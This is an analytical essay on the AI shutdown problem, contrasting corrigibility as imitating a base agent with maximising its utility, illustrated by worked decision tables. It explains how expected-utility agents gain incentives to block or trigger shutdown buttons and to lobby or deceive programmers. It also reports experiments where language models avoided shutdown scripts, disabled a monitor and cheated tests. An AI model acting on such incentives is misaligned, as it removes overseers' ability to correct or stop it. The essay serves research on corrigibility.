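# Corrigibility as imitating a base agent or as maximising its utility

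## What does the shutdown problem ask of an agent?

Some researchers want artificial agents to be corrigible, meaning that the agents let their makers switch them off, repair them or change their goals. The shutdown problem is a small formal puzzle about corrigibility in an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when its programmers press the button, leave it to them whether to press it, and otherwise do its ordinary work. If a designer builds the agent by altering an existing one, "ordinary work" can mean either doing what the original agent would have done or pursuing the original agent's goal. These can require different actions, and much of the theory depends on where they do.

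### Why an agent would resist its off switch

The agents in the original puzzle are expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and a set of probabilities for the outcomes of each available action. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest sum. An even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers a certain utility of 6.

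Survival is not part of that recipe, yet it tends to produce agents that protect themselves. Omohundro (2008) gave the example of a chess-playing robot that will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that a robot plays no chess while it is off, so the goal of playing good chess is already a reason to stay on. *Shutdown problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, makes the same point about a machine whose only goal is to bring someone coffee.

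The same resistance arises when programmers try to change an agent's goal. Suppose an agent maximises U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, V. If they install V, the agent's later actions will serve V, and the results will probably score worse by U. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that because the agent compares its options by U, it has an incentive to prevent the change, and perhaps to hide the mistake from the programmers. Knowing about the mistake doesn't remove this incentive, because U need not give any weight to what the programmers intended.

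Soares and colleagues claim that almost any utility function gives an agent an incentive against shutdown, but their argument doesn't establish this by itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences. Staying on could serve one goal and damage another, so the conclusion needs further premises about what the goals are and how much each one counts. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that an agent whose desires are chosen at random would be biased towards preserving them. This is weaker than a near-universal rule, but it is probably enough to concern a designer. Programmers want an off switch because they don't fully trust the goals they wrote down, so they can't count on those goals to include the right amount of respect for the off switch.

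None of this is a problem for simple software. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't prevent it. The problem begins with agents that could disable the shutdown code, guard the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build other machines that have no button.

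### The 2015 definition

Nate Soares wrote the 2015 paper with Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the post that released it, presented corrigibility as a new problem area. On the paper's definition a corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and at a minimum:

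- It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it over time. Any successor agent it creates, meaning any agent or subsystem it builds, including a rewritten version of itself, must be corrigible too.

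Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that not only behaves well but has no incentive to behave badly. They rejected two easy remedies because neither met this requirement.

One remedy is to subtract utility for actions such as deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to mislead them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues think it is already a mistake to build an agent that runs this search, even if it finds nothing.

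The other remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its own utility function, so that it has something to learn from people. Their deliberately crude example is an agent whose task is to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Its rule for learning what people want is mistaken, and it has no doubts about that rule. Thorstad is more hopeful. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may end in catastrophe, so an agent that cares about catastrophe will lower its estimate of the value of carrying on. That seems right for an agent that already counts the relevant outcomes as catastrophes, but the drugging agent doesn't count them that way.

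### Three steps and two utility functions

Shutting a system down is a crude form of correction, which makes it convenient to study. Soares and colleagues stress that they don't expect anyone to bolt literal buttons onto real agents with these methods; the button is a toy case small enough for proofs. Their model has three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, a1.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o. Press is the event that o shows a pressed button.
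3. The agent takes a second action, a2.

An agent in charge of a factory might use its first action, a1, to install machinery or to persuade the programmers not to press the shutdown button. It then observes whether they pressed it (the observation o) and uses its second action, a2, to run the machines or power down. For each a1, the agent assigns a probability p(o; a1) to each observation, so it can foresee that some first actions make a press more likely. It plans backwards, working out which a2 would maximise its utility given each a1 and o, then taking the a1 with the highest expected utility. It can interfere with the button only through a1, because by the time of a2 the programmers have either pressed it or not.

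The design uses two utility functions. U_N, the function for normal operation, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and they know that it may be mistaken. U_S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues assume that someone can supply U_S, though they admit that this is unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it immediately let go of its heavy machinery, and it might need hours or days to take everything down.

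The puzzle is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U. Call the agent that maximises U_N the base agent, and the agent that maximises the new U the modified agent. (The 2015 paper writes "U_N-agent" and "U-agent".) The paper lists five desiderata for U, which in plain words come to this:

1. If the programmers press the button, the modified agent has an incentive to shut down.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
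3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build successor agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it should maximise U_N.

Later authors have shortened the list. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He notes that this is narrower than corrigibility, since it doesn't cover repairing the button or successor agents. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because he sees no harm in an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

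### Why switching functions at the press fails

The obvious way to combine the functions is to switch between them. Let U equal U_N if no press occurs and U_S if one does, where U_S assigns a fixed reward to any final action that counts as shutting down and a lower reward to any other. The modified agent then satisfies the first desideratum, because it shuts down after a press whatever the size of the reward, provided the alternatives get less.

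The size of the reward matters earlier, at a1. If the agent maximised U_S alone, adding 50 to every value in it would not change the agent's choices. But U contains both functions, which puts the reward on the same scale as the value of normal operation, and the agent compares the two before the button press.

For example, let normal operation be worth 10 under U_N if no press occurs, and let the chance of a press be 50%. The agent could also act to lower that chance to 10% (block) or raise it to 90% (seek), but either action reduces the value of normal operation to 9. Expected utility is the chance of no press times the value of normal operation, plus the chance of a press times the shutdown reward.

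| Shutdown reward | Leave the button alone | Block | Seek | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Blocks the button |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leaves it alone |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Seeks a press |

Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper generalises the top row. Suppose a first action lowers the chance of a press but scores lower on U_N than some default action if no press occurs. Then the modified agent prefers this blocking action to the default whenever the shutdown reward is below some threshold. The proof is a line of algebra. The gain from blocking is the probability shifted from "pressed" to "unpressed", multiplied by the difference between what normal operation is still worth and the shutdown reward. The agent weighs this gain against the utility lost by blocking in the cases where no press was coming anyway. In the example, the agent blocks when 0.4 × (9 − reward)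 exceeds 0.5 × 1, which happens when the reward is below 7.75.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. For any costly action that raises the chance of a press, there is a threshold above which the modified agent prefers that action, and here the threshold is 10.25. Soares and colleagues regard this as potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

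*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a blog post that retells the paper through casino bets, treats the theorems as ordinary consequences of maximising expected value. They don't depend on any special facts about machines. Suppose a gambler has an even chance of winning $100 or $10, which is worth $55 on average. If the casino offers a smaller top prize of $90 but improves the odds so that the bet is worth $70, the gambler should take it. An agent makes the same kind of trade when it accepts a less valuable form of normal operation, its top prize, in exchange for blocking its shutdown button.

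Not everyone considers it a fault for an AI to want to be shut down. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) recommends giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, and blocking shutdown with barriers that people remove once the AI has done something useful for them. The plan relies on these barriers instead of trying to keep the AI neutral about shutdown.

With the reward at exactly 10, the agent in the table leaves the button alone. It gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so changing the odds of a press gains it nothing and incurs a penalty of 1. For this simple case, the general rule from Soares and colleagues is to set the reward to the highest value of U_N that the agent could reach with no press. The reward can be slightly off if the penalty for interfering is large enough. In the example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 works, but if the penalty were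 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. With no penalty, even a reward of exactly 10 would only make the agent indifferent between interfering and not interfering.

Balancing the pressed and unpressed cases in this way removes only the incentives that come from a gap between them. The normal reward, U_N, may separately give the agent an incentive to press the button or disable it, and the correction won't cancel that incentive. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) illustrates this with a toy agent that produces cars.

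The larger difficulty is that the utility the agent expects from normal operation may not stay at 10. The designers may not know the figure when they build the agent, and it changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery. Normal operation is now worth far more than the fixed reward, so the agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. An agent that suffers a heavy loss has a reason to get someone to press it.

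Thornley reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. He considers an agent that discovers facts and could have a short or a long working life, making from zero to five discoveries in either. Suppose it prefers more facts to fewer within each length, can rank any two lives or call them equal, and ranks them consistently. Then each short life can tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one, at most 6 are ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it shuts down. Thornley takes the 2015 theorems and his own to suggest that agents will rarely lack such a preference. A single fixed reward would have to produce an exact tie every time. Armstrong's utility indifference replaces it with a correction that adjusts so that the agent values the pressed and unpressed cases equally.

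### The sentence in doubt

Four of the desiderata concern the shutdown button and the agent's obedience to it. The last covers everything else the agent does: "Otherwise, a U-agent should maximize U_N." Soares and colleagues don't define this requirement further, but they note that it is in tension with the fourth, which concerns successor agents.

Restatements of this requirement differ from the original. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* paraphrases it as a demand to "behave as a normal maximizer of the intended utility function". That wording adds a reference to how some other, normal agent behaves. It also calls the utility function "intended", though Soares and colleagues called it potentially flawed and untrusted. Thornley's clause about pursuing goals competently mentions neither U_N nor any other agent.

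The sentence is easy to apply at a2. If the button hasn't been pressed, the agent should take whichever action scores best by U_N. It is much harder to apply at a1, because the agent has to act before it knows whether "otherwise" applies. Asking what the base agent would do doesn't settle how the agent should act there either. If U_N assigns no value to time spent switched off, the top row of the table applies to a base agent that knows about the button and expects it to work, and blocking the press scores higher by U_N.

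## What is the difference between copying a base agent and maximising its utility?

The last desideratum can be read as a rule about what the modified agent does or about what it tries to achieve. On the imitation reading, the modified agent must choose exactly what the base agent would choose until it observes a press. On the maximisation reading, it must choose whatever has the highest expected U_N, even if the base agent would choose something else.

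### The two definitions

The terms that both readings need come from *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy assigns a probability to each available action after every possible history, so it fully specifies what an agent would do, including where it would choose at random. Let π_B be the base agent's policy and π_M the modified agent's, and let π(a | h) be the probability that a policy π assigns to action a after history h.

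The imitation reading requires that:

π_M(a | h) = π_B(a | h) for every action a and every history h without a press.

In the three-step model, this covers the choice of a1, and the choice of a2 after an observation showing that the button has not been pressed. It does not apply after a press, when the base agent might keep working but the modified agent has to stop.

The maximisation reading compares policies by their results. Take all the policies that shut down after a press and work out the expected U_N of each. The modified agent's policy must be one of those with the highest value:

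π_M ∈ argmax E[U_N; π], over all policies π that shut down after a press.

Here "argmax" means the set of policies that reach the maximum. The comparison gives no weight to U_S, but a button press still matters to the agent because the agent usually collects less U_N after shutting down. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs about the button to use in the expectation, and proposals differ on this. The plain version uses the agent's real beliefs about its own future.

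Soares and colleagues use the language of both maximising and copying. Their desideratum is that the modified agent should maximise U_N, but elsewhere they describe agents that "act exactly like" a U_N-agent with a certain belief. The difference is easy to miss because the base agent in their model is an exact maximiser. Armstrong and O'Rourke define two of their aims in terms of behaviour. With "effective disbelief", an agent behaves as if some event would never happen. With a "seamless transition", it moves from one reward function to another without having acted as though it expected the change. Both aims compare the agent with one that doesn't expect the event. This is closer to the imitation reading, though the methods work by changing what the agent maximises.

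### When the readings agree

The two readings require the same behaviour if three conditions hold:

1. The base agent is an exact maximiser of expected U_N.
2. Only one policy is best.
3. The base agent has the same beliefs as the modified agent and is in the same situation, with the same available actions, the same consequences and the same prospects after a press.

Under these conditions, a maximiser can choose only the base agent's policy, so copying and maximising result in the same policy.

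The condition about beliefs and situation is hard to meet. If pressing the button would stop the modified agent but leave the base agent running, the two agents face different futures and may have different best policies. Their futures match if nobody can ever press the button, or if the button would cut the power to either agent. But the second kind of match doesn't make the modified agent any safer, because if the base agent would block the button, the modified agent will block it too, whether it copies the base agent or maximises the base agent's utility.

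### One policy, many utility functions

Even a perfect match in behaviour doesn't show what an agent is maximising. Multiplying all its utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, doesn't change its choices.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two agents that bet on a coin toss. One is certain that the coin will land tails. The other has ordinary beliefs about the coin but receives the same reward whenever it lands heads, whatever it bet, so its bets matter only if the coin lands tails. Both agents will bet on tails at any odds, so someone watching them bet couldn't tell which one had the unusual belief and which had the unusual reward.

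A designer can replace an agent's goal completely and still keep its resistance to shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with an agent that plans far ahead and protects its goal so that it can go on pursuing it. The paper then builds a second agent that cares only about the reward for its next action, and sets that reward to the total value that the first agent expected from the action. As long as the same actions have the same results for both agents, they have the same best policy. If the first agent would disable its off switch, the second will too, because disabling the switch now carries a high immediate reward.

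Experiments on existing systems are ambiguous in the same way. Thorstad describes tests in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes this result as some models tampering with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task, which a maximiser of task completion would also do.

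But an instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them how to shut themselves down. A model that ranked its original instructions above the warning could have behaved much the same way. The tests show that some models will avoid a shutdown, but not that they were maximising anything.

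### Where the readings part

Suppose two delivery routes are equally good by U_N, but one passes the programmers' office, where they might inspect the robot and press its button after the parcel has arrived. If the base agent picks a route at random, a copy must do so too, whereas a maximiser may always take the route that avoids the office. Hudson notes that how an agent breaks ties can affect when people send it a correction, so his main theorem compares agents that break ties with the same probabilities. A designer who prefers the maximisation reading would need a similar rule.

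The two approaches differ more when the base agent makes mistakes or has limited abilities. If it overlooks a better plan, an agent that copies it can't use that plan, while a maximiser would. Some oversights are useful, though, because a base agent that hasn't noticed it could guard its button won't guard it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* gives the example of Q-learning, a standard method for training agents with rewards. A Q-learner values each state by the best continuation available from it, so it doesn't account for interruptions or learn to avoid them. The entry says more general agents probably wouldn't share this blind spot. If the modified agent did notice the button, copying the Q-learner would still keep it from interfering, but maximising the Q-learner's utility would not.

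It isn't clear what copying means when the copier is less able than the original. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, imagines a person who stacks some blocks in 3 seconds on 95% of attempts and topples them on the other 5%. A robot can topple the blocks just as the person does, but it needs 10 seconds to stack them. Stacking slowly never matches what the person does, while toppling the blocks matches it 5% of the time, so a robot that maximises its chance of a match will topple the blocks every time. People would want it to stack them slowly.

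Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation. The robot could maximise the quality of the result, or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. This is less of a worry if the modified agent shares the base agent's hardware and software, but it becomes one again if the modified agent is a separate model trained to copy the base agent.

The two readings can also lead to different actions because of how other people treat the agent. Suppose a laboratory admits only robots with a working off switch. The base agent never asks to enter because it expects a refusal. A copy won't ask either, even though its off switch works and the laboratory would let it in. A maximiser will ask. Hudson's comparison of performance assumes that an action leads to the same outcome whatever goal the agent has. He expects that exceptions will tend to favour corrigible agents, because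 people will probably be more willing to cooperate with them.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if an agent's reward function can affect the world directly, the agent may want to change that function to convince others that it will cooperate. A maximiser that gains from people's trust has a reason to look corrigible whether or not it is, while a copy has that reason only if the base agent did.

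### A project that the agent may not finish

For shutdown, the most important difference is the future each agent plans for. Consider a project that lowers U_N by 4 units now and raises it by 10 on completion. There is a 0.7 probability that the programmers will press the button before then, in which case the agent loses the 4 units and gains nothing. The base agent plans on staying in charge throughout, perhaps because it has no button. The modified agent has a button and knows how likely a press is. Suppose it could also block the button at a loss of 1 unit.

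| Plan | Value if the agent expects to continue | Value with a 0.7 chance of a press |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the project | 0 | 0 |
| Start and leave the button alone | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 |
| Block the button, then start | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |

The base agent starts the project and has no reason to block the button. A copy does the same and loses 1 unit on average. A maximiser would avoid that loss by blocking the button if it loses less than 6 units by doing so, and by declining the project otherwise. If blocking were impossible, it would start the project only when the chance of a press was below 0.6.

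The maximiser has a stronger motive to block a press once the work has begun. If it learns about the button only after spending the 4 units, it expects 3 units if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it blocks it. It would therefore give up as many as 7 units to block a press.

*AI Safety Gridworlds (2017)*, a set of small test environments for agents that learn from rewards, includes a similar choice. An agent that leaves the interruption mechanism alone has a 50% chance of never reaching its goal. If shutdown earns nothing and the agent can disable the mechanism with a short detour, it maximises its expected reward by taking the detour.

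The same split appears in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, in an environment with rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. One version of the agent foresees that a correction would make it collect diamonds, which is bad by its present reward function, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. Another version chooses each action as if its present goal would guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

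The second version behaves well because its plans ignore the fact that its reward function may change. The paper doesn't claim that this is always better. Such an agent won't resist the user's corrections, but it also won't protect its reward function from accidents. Designers have to decide whether accepting corrections matters more than preventing accidental changes.

### What can be said for each reading

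Imitation is easier to test than maximisation. Programmers can give both agents the same inputs and compare their choices, without calculating expected U_N or knowing which plan is best. Any difference before a button press counts as a failure, though if the policies involve chance, programmers need enough trials to compare frequencies. If the base agent has a long record of useful work, they also have some reason to expect the copy to work well, at least in familiar situations. Testing is less helpful for rare opportunities to disable the button, which may never come up in the trials.

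According to Arbital's entry on mimicry, the main safety advantage of an agent that copies its user is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". This rules out most catastrophes, except those the user would have caused in its place. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate humans would pose an extinction risk, and reject all of them. But their conclusion is about copying humans. In the shutdown problem, the base agent maximises a function that its makers distrust, and a perfect copy of that agent would have the same faults.

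One of those faults may be resistance to correction. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman simulates an agent that runs a car factory. In each time step, it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity for lobbying. Electric cars are worth 1 each. Petrol cars are worth 2 each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 afterwards. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button after six steps.

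The simulated agent lobbies to delay the button press whenever it has any power to do so. It gives up one petrol car, worth 2, for each step of lobbying, but each extra step before the press lets it earn up to 20 instead of 10. It switches to electric cars as soon as people press the button, so a programmer who tested only its response to a press would find nothing wrong. A faithful copy of this agent would lobby just as hard.

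A designer can avoid this by copying a base agent that has no reason to resist. Hudson's method lets the original agent refuse corrections without penalty, so it gains nothing by blocking them. The modified agent gets the reward that each action would have earned if it had refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting. In the project example, starting would score 6 and blocking first would score 5, so the modified agent would start, leave the button alone and stop when told.

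Hudson tried this on three language models by describing the goal in their prompts. The models had to solve coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, while a monitor was set to shut them down if it detected an intent to cheat. When their goal was simply to pass and they had the information needed to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time, compared with 1.0% with the transformed goal. But they still cheated in 92.2% of cases with the transformed goal, compared with 87.0% with the original one. An experiment with prompts mostly measures how models follow instructions, but the results are what one would expect if the method removed the resistance to shutdown and kept the original goal's other faults.

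The method doesn't save the unfinished project, either. Hudson claims that his transformation doesn't reduce performance, but he compares the agents only up to the first correction signal, so he doesn't count any loss from work that the agent then has to abandon.

The argument for maximisation is stronger here. A maximising agent that expects to stop soon can choose shorter projects, or decline to start a building that it would probably leave half-finished, while the copy starts the building anyway. The copy's average loss of 1 unit might not trouble the programmers, since they may be pressing the button because U_N is wrong, but they might still have to deal with a half-finished building.

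The same calculation that leads a maximiser to decline also leads it to block the button when blocking loses little enough utility. In the example, the threshold is 6 units, and a capable agent may find ways to block that lose much less. It may also interfere with its own shutdown code. Arbital's entry on utility indifference explains that if programmers add a shutdown routine to an agent that still searches for ways to achieve its old goal, the agent will have an incentive to remove the routine. The maximisation reading assumes that the agent shuts down after a press, but a maximiser that can rewrite itself has a reason to prevent that shutdown. To keep it from interfering, a designer has to change the beliefs about the button that it uses in its calculation, or give it some other reason to leave the button alone.

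## Which beliefs should the base agent be given?

A designer who wants to change an agent's beliefs about its button has to decide how likely the agent should think a press is and what the agent should expect to do after one. Neither reading of the last desideratum settles these choices.

Under the imitation reading, the designer copies a base agent, but base agents with the same goal can make different choices. Suppose a supplier offers a robot a discount worth 1 unit, on condition that its owners pay a penalty of 5 if anyone presses its shutdown button before the job is done. A base agent with no button takes the discount because it can't trigger the penalty. Another base agent has a dummy button that only lights a lamp. The supplier still charges the penalty if someone presses it, so this agent has to estimate how often people press it. Both agents maximise U_N and nobody can switch either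 of them off, yet a copy of the first may sign a contract that a copy of the second refuses.

The maximisation reading's formula also doesn't specify the probabilities or what the agent predicts it will do later. Soares and colleagues think an agent that acts as if nobody will press the button can satisfy the last desideratum, "for an appropriate interpretation" of otherwise maximising U_N.

### Four rules for the first action

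Under all four rules below, the agent's second action, a2, is to shut down if there was a press and otherwise to take whichever action scores best by U_N. The rules differ in how the agent values a first action, a1, before it knows whether a press will come.

1. The carry-on rule: maximise expected U_N, supposing that the agent will pursue U_N whatever happens. A base agent with a dummy button would choose this way.
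2. The foresight rule: maximise expected U_N, foreseeing that the agent will shut down after a press. A base agent would choose this way if the button cut its power.
3. The conditioning rule: maximise E[U_N | not Press; a1], the expected U_N given that no press occurs. This suits a base agent that has learned that the button will stay unpressed and draws every conclusion that follows.
4. The intervention rule: maximise E[U_N; do(not Press), a1], the expected U_N if something from outside held the button in its unpressed position. This suits a base agent that believes someone has jammed the button.

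The first two rules can be written in the notation of the three-step model. Let A_N(a1, o) be the second action that scores best by U_N, and let A(a1, o) be the one the modified agent will really take. These are the same action unless o shows a press, in which case A(a1, o) is shutting down. The agent maximises:

Carry-on: Σ p(o; a1) × U_N(a1, o, A_N(a1, o)), summed over all observations o.

Foresight: Σ p(o; a1) × U_N(a1, o, A(a1, o)), summed over all observations o.

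The conditioning rule keeps the carry-on formula but changes the probabilities. It gives every observation of a press zero probability and divides the remaining probabilities by p(not Press; a1) so that they add up to 1. If an action makes a press certain, this divisor is zero and the action's value is undefined. The intervention rule also gives a press zero probability, but it leaves the agent's beliefs about the causes of a press unchanged.

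Soares and colleagues proved that an agent under the 2015 version of utility indifference behaves as the conditioning rule describes. They also suggested that counterfactual reasoning might repair its faults, and the intervention rule is one way to make that suggestion precise.

Each rule gives a designer both a quantity to maximise and a base agent to copy, so the designer can choose the agent's beliefs separately from choosing between imitation and maximisation.

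### One coin and four choices

The following example is not from the literature, though it borrows its coin and its button-pressing arm from Soares and colleagues. A coin will pay 10 units if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and the agent has to be running to collect the money. The programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, whatever the coin does. The agent can take one of four first actions:

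- Work: do the job and leave the button alone.
- Block: pay 1 unit to make a press impossible.
- Arm: pay 1 unit for a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The programmers may still press it if the coin lands heads.
- Bet: work, and also sign a contract that pays 1 unit if nobody presses the button and costs 5 if someone does.

The cost of blocking, the cost of the arm and the result of the bet count in every case, including after a shutdown.

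| Rule | Work | Block | Arm | Bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry-on | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Work |
| 2. Foresight | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Block |
| 3. Conditioning | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 | Arm |
| 4. Intervention | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Bet |

Under the carry-on rule, the agent expects to collect from the coin even after a press, so the coin is always worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Blocking and building the arm each reduce this by 1 and gain nothing, so either one leaves 4. The bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, which brings the total to 3. The agent therefore works and leaves the button alone.

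An agent with foresight knows that it will collect only if the coin lands heads and nobody presses the button. If it works, the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so working is worth 2.5. The bet again subtracts 2, leaving 0.5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads and the programmers also leave it alone. The chance of this is also 0.25, so the arm is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Blocking keeps the agent running for certain and is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent blocks.

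The conditioning rule counts only the cases without a press. If the agent works, the coin lands heads in half of those cases, because the programmers' decision doesn't depend on the coin. Working is worth 5 and blocking is worth 4. The agent always wins the bet in these cases, so betting is worth 5 + 1 = 6. The arm ensures a press whenever the coin lands tails, so the coin lands heads in every case without a press. The arm is therefore worth 10 − 1 = 9, more than the other options, so the agent builds it.

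Under the intervention rule, the agent also assumes that the button stays unpressed, so working, blocking and betting are again worth 5, 4 and 6. But it doesn't treat the unpressed button as evidence about the coin. It imagines that the arm is in place, the coin may land tails, and something keeps the button unpressed anyway. The arm then wastes 1 unit, so blocking is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and the agent takes the bet.

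The foresight row also gives the true value of each action by U_N, since the modified agent will shut down after a press. By U_N, working is worth 1.5 units less than blocking. The programmers may be happy to give that up for a button that works, since they don't trust U_N. The arm and the bet are harder to defend, because both score lower than working even by U_N. The arm also shuts the agent down when the programmers didn't ask for it, and the bet leaves someone with a penalty of 5 half the time.

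The choices depend on the numbers, in a way that differs between rules. If the chance that the programmers press falls to 0.1, the bet gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. Under the carry-on rule, the bet is then worth 5.4 and working is worth 5. Under foresight, the bet is worth 4.9, working 4.5 and blocking 4. Agents following either rule would take the bet, which is the right choice by U_N.

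The conditioning and intervention rows don't change. Agents following those rules would prefer the bet to plain work at any probability of a press below 1, and a penalty of 5,000 wouldn't change that preference. The conditioning agent would build the arm even if the programmers were never going to press the button.

### What each agent gets wrong

Only the foresight rule uses accurate beliefs throughout, and those beliefs are the agent's reason to block. The difference between the carry-on value and the foresight value of any action is the chance of a press multiplied by the utility the agent would lose by stopping. For working, this is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Blocking removes all of that loss, so an agent with foresight prefers blocking to working whenever blocking itself lowers utility by less than 2.5.

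Blocking really is the best of the four actions by U_N, so an agent that maximises expected U_N and doesn't block must be using an inaccurate forecast somewhere. The designer can choose which part of the forecast to make inaccurate, or can leave the forecast accurate and change the utility function.

Under the carry-on rule, the agent is wrong about its own future conduct. It knows that there is an even chance of a press, so it refuses the bet. Its mistake is about a2, where it expects to collect from the coin after a press although it will in fact shut down. It therefore values working at 5 instead of 2.5. It ignores the button because it believes a press won't interrupt its work, which leaves it no reason to prevent or cause one.

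The same mistake makes it a poor planner. Like the base agent in the earlier project example, it would start work it will probably have to abandon. It also has no reason to arrange for someone to take over when it stops.

The carry-on agent is indifferent to the button only while nothing else that U_N rewards depends on a press. Suppose someone has already committed the agent to the bet. Leaving the button alone is now worth 3, while blocking is worth 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, so the agent will block. Similarly, a press in Holtman's simulated car factory changes the value of a petrol car. Under either the conditioning or the intervention rule, an agent committed to the bet would leave the button alone, because it would value doing so at 6 and blocking at 5.

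Those two rules treat a press as impossible, so the agent has no motive to block one. This false belief makes the bet look safe, and with conditioning it also distorts the agent's beliefs about what causes a press. Once the arm exists, the conditioning agent treats heads as certain, though the coin is still fair. The intervention agent keeps its accurate belief about the coin only because it ignores the arm's effect on the button. The two rules give the same values here for every action except the arm, because only the arm makes the button's state depend on the coin.

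### Ignorant and realistic agents

The carry-on and foresight rules closely resemble ideas from research on agents that can modify themselves. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model each action as having two parts, what the agent does in the world and which policy it will use at the next step. An agent that predicts its own future therefore needs to decide which policy will make the later choices.

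They define two kinds of value function that differ only on this point. An "ignorant" one assumes that the present policy will choose all later actions, whatever the agent does to itself. A "realistic" one assumes that the newly selected policy will choose them. Write π for the present policy, π′ for the new one, u for the present utility function and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives later utility less weight. The value of an action is then:

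Ignorant: E[u + γ × (the value of the future if π makes the choices)]

Realistic: E[u + γ × (the value of the future if π′ makes the choices)]

The ignorant and realistic calculations both use the present utility function to evaluate the future, just as all four rules use U_N to evaluate every outcome. The carry-on rule resembles the ignorant calculation, and the foresight rule resembles the realistic one. The match isn't exact, because Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that an agent makes to itself, whereas in the shutdown problem the programmers press the button.

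They prove that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whichever new policy comes with it, so the agent has no reason to protect or abandon its present policy. The main danger they see is that it will damage itself by accident. One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

Suppose that, in the coin example, someone offers the agent 0.1 units to erase its own program before the coin lands. Under the carry-on rule, the agent still expects to collect from the coin, so it values the offer at 5.1 and prefers it to working. Under the other three rules, it values the offer at 0.1, because an erased agent collects nothing even if nobody presses the button. A designer could avoid the problem by narrowing the carry-on rule so that the agent overlooks shutdowns caused by the button but foresees every other change to itself.

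Realistic agents do much better in the 2016 paper. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. This result formalises Omohundro's argument that agents will tend to preserve their goals. Everitt and colleagues conclude that being able to self-modify is harmless only if an agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function.

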